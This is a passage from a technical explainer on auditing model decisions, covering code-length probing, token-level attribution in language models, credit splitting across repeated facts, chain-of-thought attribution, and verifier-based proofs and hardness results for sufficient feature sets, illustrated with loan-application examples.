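A short code shows that a probe can easily read the property from the layer, but not that the model uses it. Voita and Titov replaced the weights above ELMo's lowest layer with random ones and encoded grammatical relations between words. The code took 106,000 bits from a random layer, compared with 74,000 from the trained one and 175,000 from the lowest layer. The random layer was untrained, but it still mixed in information from neighbouring words, which the probe could use. Similarly, an auditor might be able to read an applicant's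 gender from a hidden layer of a lender's model even if the model's decisions don't depend on it.

| Method | What the sender transmits | What the result describes |
|---|---|---|
| Rissanen Data Analysis | The labels of a data set | The data set |
| Description-length probing | A property of the input, to a receiver who has a hidden layer | The layer's contents |
| Code-length audit | The audited model's own decisions | The model's behaviour in one population |

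All three results depend on the chosen predictor. Usable information or PVI can replace code length in any row, depending on whether the analyst applies it to labels, properties or decisions. If the analyst changes only the predictor and keeps the list and inputs the same, any differences in the results come from the predictor.

### Decisions by a current language model

*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (Frey and Ethayarajh, 2026) applies usable information to a commercial model's choices to test whether product listings on the online marketplace Etsy have changed in ways that influence AI shopping agents. GPT-5-mini, standing in for ChatGPT, chose to "select" or "pass" on each listing. The researchers then trained a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to predict these choices with and without the listing's text. They fitted separate predictors for listings from before and after ChatGPT's release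 in November 2022, and balanced the samples so that each choice had an entropy of 1 bit.

The text saved 0.645 bits per choice for the earlier listings and 0.143 bits more for the later ones. Adjusting for price, reviews and similar factors reduced the increase to 0.117 bits. AI-assisted writing doesn't seem to explain the increase, because having GPT-5-mini rewrite old listings added only 0.018 bits. Descriptions of medicines, which follow standard templates, showed no detectable change. When the researchers varied the prompts, the model making the choices, and the model predicting them, most estimates of the increase were between 0.09 and 0.17 bits.

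Because the baseline is known to be 1 bit, the 0.645 is on average a lower limit on how much the text reveals about GPT-5-mini's choices. The increase of 0.143 is a difference between two lower limits, so it isn't a limit itself. It could also appear if the predictor for the later listings were closer to the best possible one. Frey and Ethayarajh acknowledge that training a large language model may not find the best predictor in its family. Other predictors gave similar results, which makes this explanation of the increase less likely. Because the samples were balanced, the figures don't apply directly to the mix of selections and passes that an agent would produce in use.

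## Measuring how much of a prompt a language model's answer depends on

An auditor who has only a list of decisions must train a predictor to assign probabilities to them. A language model computes such probabilities itself. It writes an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. An auditor who can see these probabilities can measure how much one answer depends on part of one prompt, without a set of past cases.

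### A ratio of two probabilities

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it. Suppose a bank gives a language model a loan application and the model answers "approve". That answer has probability 0.90 when the prompt contains the phrase "stable income" and 0.45 when it doesn't. The answer owes the phrase

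log₂(0.90 / 0.45) = 1 bit.

Encoding the answer takes 0.15 bits with the phrase in the prompt and 1.15 bits without it, a difference of 1 bit. This score resembles pointwise usable information, but both probabilities used to compute it come from the audited model.

The same phrase scores differently for a different answer. If "refuse" is the only alternative, its probability is 0.10 with the phrase and 0.55 without, which gives −2.46 bits. An answer's probability without the phrase also limits how high its score can go, so an answer that starts at 0.85 can gain at most 0.23 bits. A rise from 0.001 to 0.002 counts as a full bit, although the model would still almost never give that answer. An auditor should therefore report both probabilities with the number of bits.

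The ratio applies to an exact string of words. "Approve" and "I would approve this loan" have separate probabilities, so in a long answer, a phrase in the prompt can add bits to the measurement by changing the wording without changing the decision. The auditor can avoid this by asking for a one-word answer or by adding up the probabilities of all the wordings that express the decision.

### Treating one token as unknown

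"Without the phrase" can mean several things. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, take it to mean that the token's value is unknown. For a prompt p and a response r, the score of the token at position μ is

A_μ = log [P(r | p) / P(r | p with the value at μ unknown)].

The prompt keeps its length, but any token in the vocabulary could stand at position μ. A language model doesn't output the denominator directly, because it computes each token's probability only from the tokens before it. Shilpika and colleagues therefore average over every possible token v:

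D = Σ P(r | p with v at μ) · B(v),

where B(v) is the probability of v given the rest of the prompt, before and after the gap. Bayes' rule supplies B(v), which is proportional to

P(v | earlier tokens) · P(later prompt tokens | earlier tokens and v).

The model can compute both factors from left to right.

In the loan example, suppose only "stable" (B = 0.25) and "irregular" (B = 0.75) could fill the gap, and the probability of approval is 0.90 after "stable" and 0.30 after "irregular". Then D = 0.25 × 0.90 + 0.75 × 0.30 = 0.45, and "stable" scores 1 bit. Now suppose the application also mentions a permanent job, which raises B for "stable" to 0.75. If the two approval probabilities stay the same, D rises to 0.75 and the score falls to 0.26 bits.

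D is at least B(p_μ) · P(r | p), so a token's score is at most −log₂ B(p_μ). If the rest of the prompt makes a token 98% certain, its score is at most 0.03 bits, no matter how much the answer would change if the token were different.

A score near zero can therefore mean that the token was predictable or that it didn't matter. To tell these apart, an auditor can use a second quantity from the same paper, the entropy of B. If this entropy is high, many tokens could have appeared there, and a zero score is much better evidence that the answer doesn't depend on the token. Shilpika and colleagues found more of these high-entropy, zero-score tokens with GPT-2 and GPT-Neo than with newer models, and interpret them as a sign of incomplete training.

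They tested eight models with between 137 million and 1.7 billion parameters on seven short prompts. Some of the highest scores went to layout, such as the two labels in a prompt of the form "Sentence: … Question: …". Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct gave a muddled answer to another prompt, which began with "Passage" and asked when the Cassini space probe was launched. The second half of "Passage", the token "age", had a negative score, and "entence" was a more probable token in its place. Replacing "Passage" with "Sentence" or the non-word "Passentence" produced a more coherent answer. The negative score had correctly pointed to a cause of the poor answer, but one unrelated to the facts in the prompt.

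Shilpika and colleagues also compared their score with five older methods on six of the models. In one test, they replaced the highest-scoring tokens and measured how far the response's log-probability fell. Their score usually came first or close to it, but they used seven prompts, which is too few to establish a ranking.

The main drawback is the amount of computation: with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a prompt of 40, scoring every token means evaluating two million altered prompts. Shilpika and colleagues suggest summing over only the most probable replacements, but leave this for future work. *Double Trouble* (2021) tried a similar shortcut on a sentiment classifier, averaging over the ten most likely replacements instead of all those above a tiny probability. The overall result on a deletion test hardly changed (0.473 against 0.478), but the two sets of heatmaps had a correlation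 of only 0.72. The shortcut may therefore be good enough for comparing methods but still change the score of a word that an auditor cares about.

### Deleting text or averaging over it

Deleting parts of the prompt takes much less computation. *AttriBoT* (2024) defines the leave-one-out score of a source, such as a sentence, as the fall in the response's log-probability when the source is removed. Scoring n sources takes n + 1 runs of the model. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (2020) objects that erasing tokens produces text unlike the model's training data. It instead averages over plausible replacements from a second language model, so the result again depends on the choice of replacement distribution.

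Deleting a word can also reverse the meaning of a sentence. Suppose an application says the applicant "has not defaulted", and the probability of approval is 0.90. Deleting "not" leaves "has defaulted" and lowers that probability to 0.09, so "not" scores 3.3 bits. Averaging over likely replacements gives a lower score because most of them, such as "never", mean much the same. If "not" and these similar words have a total probability of 0.8, and the other replacements lower the approval probability to 0.10, then the average approval probability, D, is 0.74 and the score is 0.28 bits. Deletion compares two opposite statements about the applicant, while averaging measures what "not" adds to what the rest of the prompt already suggests.

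Deleting a whole sentence usually leaves normal text, and it is impossible to average over every possible sentence, so deletion is the practical choice for sentences and documents. Averaging is safer for single words.

### Facts that appear more than once

Both approaches fail when a prompt repeats information. Suppose the application states the applicant's income on the form and again in a cover letter. Approval has probability 0.90 with both mentions, 0.89 with either one alone, and 0.45 with neither. Each mention scores log₂(0.90/0.89) = 0.016 bits, but together they score 1 bit. An auditor who tested each sentence separately would conclude that income didn't matter.

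Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, score each part of the context by its mutual information with the output, given all the other parts. They prove that exact duplicates both score zero and count this as an advantage, because repeating an instruction shouldn't make it look more important. That is reasonable for the second copy, but the first one loses its score too. They also state that adding redundant text leaves the original scores unchanged, which conflicts with the first result whenever the added text is a copy of something that had a positive score.

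Testing pairs of sentences would reveal the problem. *FRUGALPROMPT* (Raiyan, Ishmam and colleagues, 2025) defines the interaction of two tokens as the harm from deleting both, minus the harm from deleting each alone. For the two mentions of income, this is 1 − 0.016 − 0.016 = 0.97 bits. A repeated fact produces a large positive interaction, while two pieces that the answer needs together typically produce a negative one, although Raiyan and colleagues expect a negative interaction for redundant tokens. Testing all pairs among 40 sentences takes 780 runs and would still miss a fact stated three times.

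*ContextCite* (2024) fits a linear model to the effects of removing random subsets of the context. Some of these removals take out both mentions, so both get nonzero scores. If each mention is absent half the time, independently of the other, and the linear model predicts log-probability, each gets a score of 0.5 bits. The total is correct, but each score is half what a single mention would get.

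Repetition is common in real documents. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) examined questions about long PDFs, where other researchers had marked the location of each answer. In 19.5% of the 154 questions in the main sample, a fact needed for the answer also appeared somewhere else. The same was true of 14 out of 26 questions about financial reports, drawn partly from an earlier sample. A language model annotated the copies, and a check by two human reviewers suggested that it had missed some.

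They then covered parts of the documents and asked the questions again. The table includes only questions about repeated facts that the model answered correctly when nothing was covered.

| Model | Questions | Still correct with the marked location covered | Still correct with every known copy covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86% | 31% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 77% | 31% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 94% | 53% |
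| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 25 | 76% | 20% |

Depending on the model, 41% to 56% of the answers stayed the same in the first test but changed in the second. Covering random lines of the same total area changed at most about 10% of answers. The samples are small, but the effect is large in all four models. Some answers stayed the same in both tests because the value was still visible in a figure or logo.

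Yuan and colleagues also ran *ContextCite* on Qwen3-4B. The passage containing the answer had an average rank of 2.7 when the fact appeared once and 13.0 when it had copies. With copies, the marked passage's score was about a third of the usual score, and all the copies together scored about as much as a single passage normally does, so the credit was split as in the income example.

The remedy is to find every copy and remove them all at once. For each of the three open models, an automatic search closed 78% of the gap between covering one location and covering every known copy, though it found only about half of the pages with copies. Even a complete search can't show which copy the model used, because removing any one copy leaves the answer in place.

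Low scores can also lead an auditor to credit the model's prior knowledge for an answer that came from the context. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes a rule that attributes an answer to knowledge stored in the model's weights if no part of the context has a positive leave-one-out score. A context that states a fact twice can also produce no positive scores. Removing every copy of the fact distinguishes the two cases, because the model should still give an answer it already knew.

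### Text written before the answer

Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. According to *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), information from the input can then reach the answer directly or through the reasoning. A score computed only on the final answer can miss information that passes through the reasoning.

Suppose the model first writes "The income is stable" and then "approve". The first sentence has probability 0.80 if the prompt mentions stable income and 0.10 if it doesn't, a difference of 3 bits. After that sentence, "approve" has probability 0.95 whether or not the prompt mentions stable income. The mention therefore contributes 0 bits to the final answer, even though it led to the sentence that determined the answer. Scoring the reasoning and the answer together gives 3 bits, but this includes the mention's effect on the exact wording of the reasoning.

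To measure the effect on the decision, the auditor has to let the model write new reasoning in each run. If the model approves in 180 of 200 runs with the phrase and 90 of 200 without it, the estimate is 1 bit, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.8 to 1.2. Testing one phrase this way takes 400 runs but needs only the model's text.

*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) traces how a prompt affects an answer through one particular piece of reasoning. Its method, AttriCoT, divides the prompt, reasoning and answer into units such as sentences. It removes each unit in turn, measures the change in the log-probability of every later unit, and fits a linear model to the results. For 10 units of prompt and 30 of output, this takes 40 runs plus one on the original text. In the loan example, it would link the phrase to the reasoning sentence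 and that sentence to the approval. AttriCoT averages log-probabilities over the tokens in a unit, so its scores are not total bits.

Wei and colleagues tested AttriCoT on four open reasoning models and five sets of problems. On school mathematics problems, its scores predicted the effects of removing text up to 15–30% better, depending on the model, than a method from *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) that masks one sentence at a time. The improvement over asking a language model which steps mattered was 70–165%. *Tokengeist* (2026) recursively traces an answer back through earlier turns of a conversation.

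### Noise bottlenecks in transformers

Before these methods, *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers* measured the bits inside the network. The researchers trained BERT, a transformer, to classify texts, then applied the method used on image classifiers to it. They added the noise after one of BERT's 12 layers and scored each token by the total bits at its position.

They removed the highest-scoring 11% of tokens and measured how far the probability of the original class fell:

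| Texts | Noise bottleneck | Integrated Gradients | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.229 | 0.090 | 0.038 |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI, matched) | 0.374 | 0.226 | 0.244 |
| Sentence pairs (RTE) | 0.059 | 0.043 | 0.014 |
| News articles (AG News) | 0.029 | 0.036 | 0.033 |

The bottleneck did best on three of these collections and worst on the news articles, although the paper claims that it outperforms both alternatives on four datasets. The choice of layer also mattered here. In a separate test on film reviews, layers 1, 8 and 9 gave the most useful scores, and the table uses layer 9. By that layer, each position contains information from other words, so the bits at a position don't all concern the word there.

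### Cost, agreement and access

Removing text many times for every answer is slow. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, speed this up by predicting the effects of removal from attention weights, the numbers that determine how strongly a transformer draws on each earlier token. Their method, AT2, learns how much to rely on each of the model's attention heads. Training takes 2,000 examples with 32 removals each, or about 64,000 runs of the model. After that, scoring an answer takes less than half the time of one run, while fitting a separate linear model to each answer takes at least 32 runs for similar quality. AT2 therefore saves time overall, including training, after about 2,000 answers.

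To measure how well scores agree with actual removals, Cohen-Wang and colleagues remove random sets of sources, add up the scores of those that remain, and calculate the rank correlation between these sums and the probabilities of the response. AT2 did almost as well as linear models fitted to each answer separately. Leave-one-out scores would do badly on this test when the prompt states the income twice, because they predict a loss of 0.03 bits from removing both mentions when the real loss is 1 bit. Shilpika and colleagues did not compare their score with AT2 or *ContextCite*, so we don't know how well it agrees with these newer methods.

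Other methods use more of the model's internal calculations. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the difference between two inputs backwards through the network and gives each token a positive or negative score. In tests with relevant facts hidden in long texts, it recovered 5.67 to 24.33 percentage points more of those facts than FlashTrace, a competing method. *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) divides credit among tokens by averaging each one's contribution over all possible subsets. To make this feasible, it replaces the language model with a simpler predictor built from hidden states, so the scores describe that predictor and may not hold for the model itself.

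| Access needed | Method | Runs of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Repeated sampling with and without a phrase | Hundreds per phrase |
| Text only | Removing every copy of a fact (Yuan and colleagues) | One per fact, plus the original and the search for copies |
| Output probabilities | Averaging over one token (Shilpika and colleagues) | One per vocabulary entry for each position |
| Output probabilities | Leave-one-out (*AttriBoT*) | One per source, plus one |
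| Output probabilities | AttriCoT (Wei and colleagues) | One per unit, plus one |
| Output probabilities | Random removals (*ContextCite*) | 128 in the test by Yuan and colleagues |
| Weights or activations | AT2 (Cohen-Wang and colleagues) | Less than half, after 64,000 for training |
| Weights or activations | Noise bottleneck | A new optimisation for each text |

Methods in the middle group need the probability of a fixed answer under an altered prompt, and averaging over a token also needs the probabilities of the prompt's own tokens. Shilpika and colleagues note that these probabilities are easy to get when the model runs locally rather than through a chatbot or a vendor's interface. Even then, the same prompt can give slightly different probabilities on each run, because graphics processors don't always do arithmetic in the same order. Shilpika and colleagues used deterministic settings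 to prevent this. An auditor who can't use such settings should repeat the measurement on an unchanged prompt before interpreting a score as small as 0.016 bits.

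## Proving that part of the input is enough

If four fields of a loan application are enough to guarantee a refusal, an auditor needs to know at most four fields to be sure of the refusal. Any set of fields that guarantees the decision therefore gives an upper limit on how much of the input the decision needs. Auditors can often prove that a set is enough, either by running the model a few hundred times or by using software that covers every allowed change at once. Proving that no smaller set is enough is generally much harder, because the auditor has to rule out every smaller set, including those with entirely different fields.

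### Certifying a set with random draws

Suppose an auditor has already chosen a set of features for one applicant. To test it, the auditor holds those features at their actual values, draws the others from the replacement distribution and runs the model, 299 times in all. If the decision never changes, the auditor can state with 95% confidence that at most 1% of draws would change it. In other words, the set is δ-sufficient with δ = 0.99. If more than 1% of draws changed the decision, the chance of seeing no change in 299 independent draws would be less than

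0.99²⁹⁹ = 0.0495.

In general, n draws without a change certify a set at 95% confidence if δⁿ is at most 0.05. That takes 59 draws for δ = 0.95 and 2,995 for δ = 0.999. The number of draws doesn't depend on the type of model or the size of the input, so a photograph with 150,000 colour values needs the same number as a form with 14 fields. For a yes/no decision, 299 unchanged draws also show that the distortion is at most 0.005, so the size of the set is an upper limit on R(0.005).

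An auditor who decides in advance to allow one changed decision can still get the same certificate, with 473 draws. If the auditor decided this only after seeing the change, the stated confidence would be too high.

The certificate covers only the distribution the auditor drew from, so a set that passes with independent draws may fail with conditional ones. It also permits rare exceptions. If one completion in 10,000 changes the decision, 299 draws will miss it 97% of the time, but the certificate will still be correct because δ = 0.99 allows up to one in 100. Finally, the 95% describes the procedure, not any particular set. A set that falls short of the standard passes less than 5% of the time, so an auditor who tests sets for 100 applicants could issue up to five faulty certificates on average.

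### Why the draws must be new

The auditor needs separate draws for choosing the set and for certifying it. Suppose a search tries 1,000 sets, each of which lets 2% of draws change the decision, and tests every set with 299 independent draws. Each set has a 0.24% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one passes is 91%. The search would then report a set as 99% sufficient even though it is no better than the others. Testing that set on 299 new draws would reject it more than 99% of the time.

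Masks fitted by gradient descent have the same problem, since the optimiser adjusts them to the noise it has sampled. A test on 299 new draws is enough to remedy this, however long the search took.

If new draws are unavailable, the auditor can make the test strict enough to cover every set the search might choose. With 1,000 sets listed in advance, the auditor can certify any set for which the decision stays the same in all 986 draws, because 0.99⁹⁸⁶ is less than 0.05/1,000.

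Anchors (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) was an early method for finding nearly sufficient sets by sampling. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025), Bassan, Elboher and colleagues checked its results with a verifier, a program that can prove that no allowed change alters a network's decision. Only 25% of Anchors' sets for handwritten digits were strictly sufficient, compared with 17% for traffic signs and 3% for small colour photographs. For SIS, another sampling method, the figures were 22%, 6% and 0%.

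This comparison holds Anchors to a stricter standard than the near-sufficiency it aims for, because a single exception fails a set. But most of the sets failed even on images that look the same as the original, since the verifier let each remaining pixel change by at most 0.01, or 0.001 for the photographs. Random draws could easily miss such exceptions, so an auditor worried about deliberate manipulation needs a proof that does not rely on random sampling.

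### Checking every allowed change

A verifier follows ranges of values through the network instead of testing one input at a time. Bassan and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that takes three features. For the input (0, 1, 1), its outputs are 15 for class 1 and 46 for class 2, so it predicts class 2. If the second and third features stay at 1 while the first takes any value from 0 to 1, a hidden neuron that adds the features with weights 2, 2 and 1 has a value between 3 and 5. Following these ranges through to the outputs gives 15 to 22 for class 1 and 46 to 55 for class 2. Because the output ranges don't overlap, the network predicts class 2 for every value of the first feature from 0 to 1, so the second and third features are sufficient.

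The usual search for a small set starts with all the features, which are always sufficient. It removes one feature and runs the verifier to check whether any allowed change to the features removed so far alters the decision. If so, the search puts the feature back. It repeats this for each remaining feature.

No feature can be removed from the final set without losing the guarantee, but a different set may be smaller. The lending rule approves an applicant if x1 and x2 are both 1 or if x3, x4 and x5 are all 1. For applicant 11111, a search that tries to remove x1 first removes x1 and x2, because the other three features still guarantee approval, and then has to keep those three. A search that tries to remove x5 first removes x5, x4 and x3 and keeps x1 and x2. Both sets are minimal, meaning that no feature can be left out, but only the second is the smallest possible.

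### Checking a smaller network first

Each run of the verifier solves an NP-complete problem, which no known algorithm can solve efficiently in every case, and a digit with 784 pixels needs 784 runs. Bassan and colleagues reduce the work by merging neurons that behave similarly into a smaller network. For each output, the merged network returns a range that includes the original network's value. Any set that is sufficient for the merged network is therefore sufficient for the original.

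A set that fails on the merged network may still be sufficient, because merging alone might have made the ranges overlap. The algorithm therefore runs the input that seemed to change the decision through the original network. If the decision does change, the feature stays in the set. Otherwise the algorithm splits some of the merged neurons and tries again. It starts with 10% of the neurons and adds 10% at each step, up to the full network if necessary.

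In the three-feature network, for example, the third feature alone is sufficient. Merging all three hidden neurons to simplify the network doesn't prove this, because the resulting ranges overlap: 4 to 28 for class 1 and 17 to 59 for class 2. Merging only two of them narrows the ranges to 8 to 22 and 37 to 55, which no longer overlap, so the proof succeeds.

Bassan and colleagues compared this algorithm with the same search on the full network:

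| Images | Weights in the network | Radius | Pixels kept when time ran out | Average time to finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | about 400,000 | 0.01 | 204 of 784 after 100 seconds (full network: 409) | 2 minutes (full network: 3.5) |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | about 4.2 million | 0.001 | 308 of 1,024 after 1,000 seconds (449) | 20 minutes (31) |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | about 600,000 | 0.01 | 231 of 1,024 after 10,000 seconds (502) | 2.8 hours (6.5) |

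An auditor can stop either search early without losing the guarantee, because every intermediate set is sufficient, although it may be larger than necessary.

The proofs hold only if each remaining pixel changes by no more than the radius in the table, which severely limits what they show. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, a radius of 0.01 lets a pixel's brightness change by at most two of its 255 steps. The radius of 0.001 is less than one step, so no other ordinary 8-bit image falls within it. Bassan and colleagues chose 0.001 because the photograph classifier was not very robust.

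Such a set guarantees less than the sufficient sets defined earlier, which fix the decision whatever the other features are. If 204 pixels of a digit pass the test, tiny changes to the other 580 will not change the label, but blanking them might. An auditor should therefore report the radius with the size of the set and not compare sizes found at different radii.

### Models that make the proof easier

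A neural additive model is a much better fit for this kind of proof. It gives each feature its own small network and adds up the results:

f(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ).

Suppose the model approves applicants whose total is zero or more. Each feature's worst case doesn't depend on the others, so let Δᵢ be the most that feature i can lower the total within the allowed radius. A set of features is sufficient for an approval exactly when the Δᵢ of the features outside it add up to no more than the applicant's total.

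Suppose an applicant has a total of 1.0 and four features that can lower it by 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9. The first three can lower it by only 0.9 together, so the auditor can leave them free and hold only the fourth. This is the smallest sufficient set, because leaving all four free could lower the total by 1.8. A search that freed the fourth feature first would have to hold the other three.

Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, turn this into an algorithm. A verifier narrows down each Δᵢ just far enough to rank the features. This often takes only three runs per feature, each on a network with a single input. A binary search then finds how many features the auditor can leave free, starting with the least important. With 23 features, the search takes about five runs on the whole model.

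They tested the algorithm on tumour records and two sets of credit records, using networks with hidden layers of 64, 64 and 32 neurons for each feature. The table compares the algorithm with a search that removes one feature at a time, starting with the ones the model is least sensitive to.

| Records | Features | Radius | Average size of the smallest set | Average size from one-at-a-time removal | Average time |
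|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 30 | 0.01 | 4.0 | 16.3 | 36 seconds (one at a time: 637) |
| CREDIT | 20 | 0.5 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 133 seconds (408) |
| FICO HELOC | 23 | 0.5 | 5.6 | 9.5 | 318 seconds (250) |

The ten-minute time limit may explain some of the difference in size, since the slower search seems to have reached it for most of the tumour records. On the CREDIT data, that search found sets almost as small as the smallest, though it did not prove that they were. These averages also leave out trivial cases, such as those where every feature was needed.

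The size of the set again depends on the radius, measured here on rescaled features. For HELOC, a dataset of home-equity credit applications, the average set grew from 2.8 features at a radius of 0.1 to 5.6 at 0.5. An auditor also has to decide whether a radius makes sense for each field. It may be reasonable for income, but a change in employment status has no natural size.

Replacing the verifier with 1,000 evenly spaced test values cut the average time to between five and seven seconds. The resulting sets were smaller, with about three features, but the verifier confirmed only 31% of them for CREDIT and 25% for HELOC. The search had removed features whose worst cases fell between the test values. People normally interpret additive models by plotting the function for each feature, and this result is a reason not to rely on those plots.

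### What happens when features interact

Additive models gain this convenience by excluding interactions, so they can't represent even the five-feature lending rule. The rule approves 11000 and 00111 and refuses 10110 and 01001. In each pair, every feature is 1 once and 0 once, so an additive model must give both pairs the same total score. But to approve both members of the first pair and refuse both members of the second, it would have to give the first pair a higher total.

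Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, study models that add up networks, some of which take several inputs. They prove that finding the smallest sufficient set for such a model can be as hard as for a general neural network, even if the number of inputs to each component is capped. They also find two ways to keep the problem manageable.

One approach is to build the model so that its features interact only within small, separate groups. The lending rule has this structure, because x1 and x2 interact only with each other, and x3, x4 and x5 interact only with one another. Each group then takes the place of a single feature in an additive model, and the algorithm still finds the smallest set.

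The other is to apply a stricter test, in which a feature that appears in two components may take a different value in each. Suppose two components contribute −2 and 3 when x2 is 0, and 3 and −2 when x2 is 1. Their real total is always 1, so x2 can't change an approval. The stricter test allows x2 to be 0 in the first component and 1 in the second, which gives a total of −4, so it rejects the set that leaves x2 free. This test never accepts an insufficient set, but it may keep features that the decision doesn't need.

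With separate groups and a radius of 0.1, the smallest sets for HELOC averaged 21% of the features and took 12 minutes to find, while one-at-a-time removal kept 55% and took 50 minutes. For German Credit, another set of loan records, the smallest sets averaged 31% and took under 4 minutes, while one-at-a-time removal kept 55% and took 27 minutes. The stricter test did worse than the best one-at-a-time search on COMPAS, a collection of criminal-justice records, keeping 51% of the features compared with 40%.

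These models are still small. Refaeli and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers don't yet scale to state-of-the-art neural networks, and they suggest imitating a general network with an additive model that includes a few interactions. A proof about the imitation would not apply to the original network, so this approach is more useful to a lender willing to make its decisions with the simpler model than to an auditor who has to examine an existing one.

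### Why finding the smallest set is hard

The problem itself is hard, even with good software. Macdonald and colleagues analyse models with yes/no features and a yes/no decision, using fair coin tosses as the replacement distribution. Given a model, an input and a number k, they ask whether any δ-sufficient set has k features or fewer. They cite a proof that this question is NP^PP-complete whenever δ is at least 1/2 and less than 1.

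NP^PP combines two kinds of difficulty. Problems in NP have answers that are quick to check but may be hard to find, such as one set among all possible sets. Problems in PP require deciding whether more than half of a huge number of possibilities meet some condition, which is like deciding whether a set keeps the decision the same in a large enough share of completions. A problem in NP^PP can involve searching for an answer that is also hard to check in this way. A complete problem is as hard as any in its class.

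Sampling removes most of the second difficulty, though the search among sets remains. The exact count is hard because a set might fall just above or below δ, but an auditor can usually leave such borderline cases undecided.

Accepting a set that is only roughly the smallest doesn't make the problem easier in general. An algorithm has an approximation factor of c if its set is never more than c times as large as the smallest one, so keeping all d features gives a factor of d. Macdonald and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm (one whose running time is limited by a fixed power of the problem's size) can guarantee a factor of d^(1−α), for any α between 0 and 1. For 784 pixels and α = 0.1, that factor is about 400. The theorem is about growing inputs, so it doesn't set an exact limit for 784 pixels, but it rules out any general guarantee much better than keeping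 everything.

The proof uses the satisfiability problem, which is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes the formula true. No known algorithm solves it efficiently in every case, and finding one would prove that P = NP. Macdonald and colleagues show how to turn any formula Φ into a model for which a good approximation to the smallest set would reveal whether Φ can be made true.

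For a formula with 10 variables and δ = 0.9, the model reads seven copies of each variable, 70 features in all, and treats a variable as true only if all seven copies are 1. It also reads 10,001 extra features. It approves if the formula is true or if every extra feature is 1. The input to explain is all 1s, so the model approves it whatever the formula is.

If some assignment makes the formula true, at most 70 features are enough for δ = 0.9. The auditor holds at 1 every copy of the variables that are true in that assignment. Each of the other variables has seven random copies, which are all 1 with probability 1/128, so the chance that any of these variables comes out true by mistake is at most 10/128, or about 8%. The model therefore reads the right assignment and approves in at least 92% of draws.

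If no assignment makes the formula true, the model approves only when all the extra features are 1. A set with fewer than 10,000 features leaves at least two of the extra features random, so the model approves with probability at most 1/4. The smallest set therefore has at least 10,000 features.

An algorithm that always returned a set at most 100 times as large as the smallest one would return at most 7,000 features in one case and at least 10,000 in the other, so it would solve the satisfiability problem. The proof rules out weaker guarantees by increasing the number of extra features.

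This result is about the worst case. A trained credit model is unlikely to contain a hidden logic puzzle, and a heuristic may find very small sets for it. But if the search fails, the auditor can't conclude that no small set exists.

### What a strict standard changes

If a set of input features must guarantee the decision, rather than make it highly probable, we no longer have to count completions, but we still have to search for the set. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) surveys earlier results on these strict sufficient sets. Finding the smallest one is NP-hard even for a decision tree, which is usually considered easy to interpret. For neural networks the problem is Σ₂ᴾ-hard, a higher level of difficulty, because we must determine whether there is a set that works for every completion.

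A strict set from which nothing can be removed is easier to find, because removing features one at a time takes only one check per feature. This method can fail when δ is below 1, because a set that fails the check may have a subset that passes. For applicant A (11000) at δ = 0.55, removing x1 from the full set leaves a 0.5 probability of approval, so the search keeps x1, and it keeps x2 for the same reason. It then removes the other three features and ends with x1 and x2, although x1 alone is enough. Repeating the search would fix this example, but Bassan and colleagues report that finding a set with no smaller passing subset is NP-hard in general, even for decision trees.

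Under the strict standard, counterexamples can sometimes prove a lower limit with little computation. Bassan and colleagues call a group of features a "contrastive reason" if changing only those features can alter the decision. Every sufficient set must include at least one feature from each such group, because otherwise the whole group would be free to change and could alter the decision.

Applicant B (00000) would be approved if x1 and x2 both changed to 1, or if x3, x4 and x5 all did. These groups share no features, so any sufficient set for B needs at least two features, one from each group. Two runs of the model are enough to prove this minimum, and x1 and x3 together are a sufficient set of that size.

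The limit can also be too low. Suppose a rule follows the majority of three features and the applicant has 111. Guaranteeing that decision takes two features. Changing it also takes two, and any two pairs of the three features overlap, so the argument proves only that at least one feature is needed. The argument also doesn't apply when δ is below 1, because a counterexample may then be rare enough to ignore.

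### When a whole data set is easier than one decision

Questions about a model's decisions as a whole can be easier to answer than questions about a single applicant. For each applicant, Bassan and colleagues calculate the probability that someone with the same values for a chosen set of features gets the same decision. They call the set globally δ-sufficient if the average of these probabilities is at least δ.

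This average never falls when the set of fixed features grows. With no features fixed, two random applicants get the same decision under the lending rule with probability 0.549. Fixing x1 raises the average to 0.645, and adding x3 raises it to 0.664. Adding x3 still makes applicant A's approval less likely, but gains for other applicants outweigh this.

For that reason, one-at-a-time removal works again. Over a fixed data set, each check only compares the decisions of records that share the same values, so the auditor runs the model once per record. Bassan and colleagues prove that finding a global set from which nothing can be removed takes polynomial time for any model, including neural networks. They also prove that, for a fixed data set, an efficient algorithm can find a global set whose size is within a constant factor of the smallest. Local sets remain NP-hard to find over the same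 data, and no efficient algorithm can guarantee a local set within any bounded factor of the smallest.

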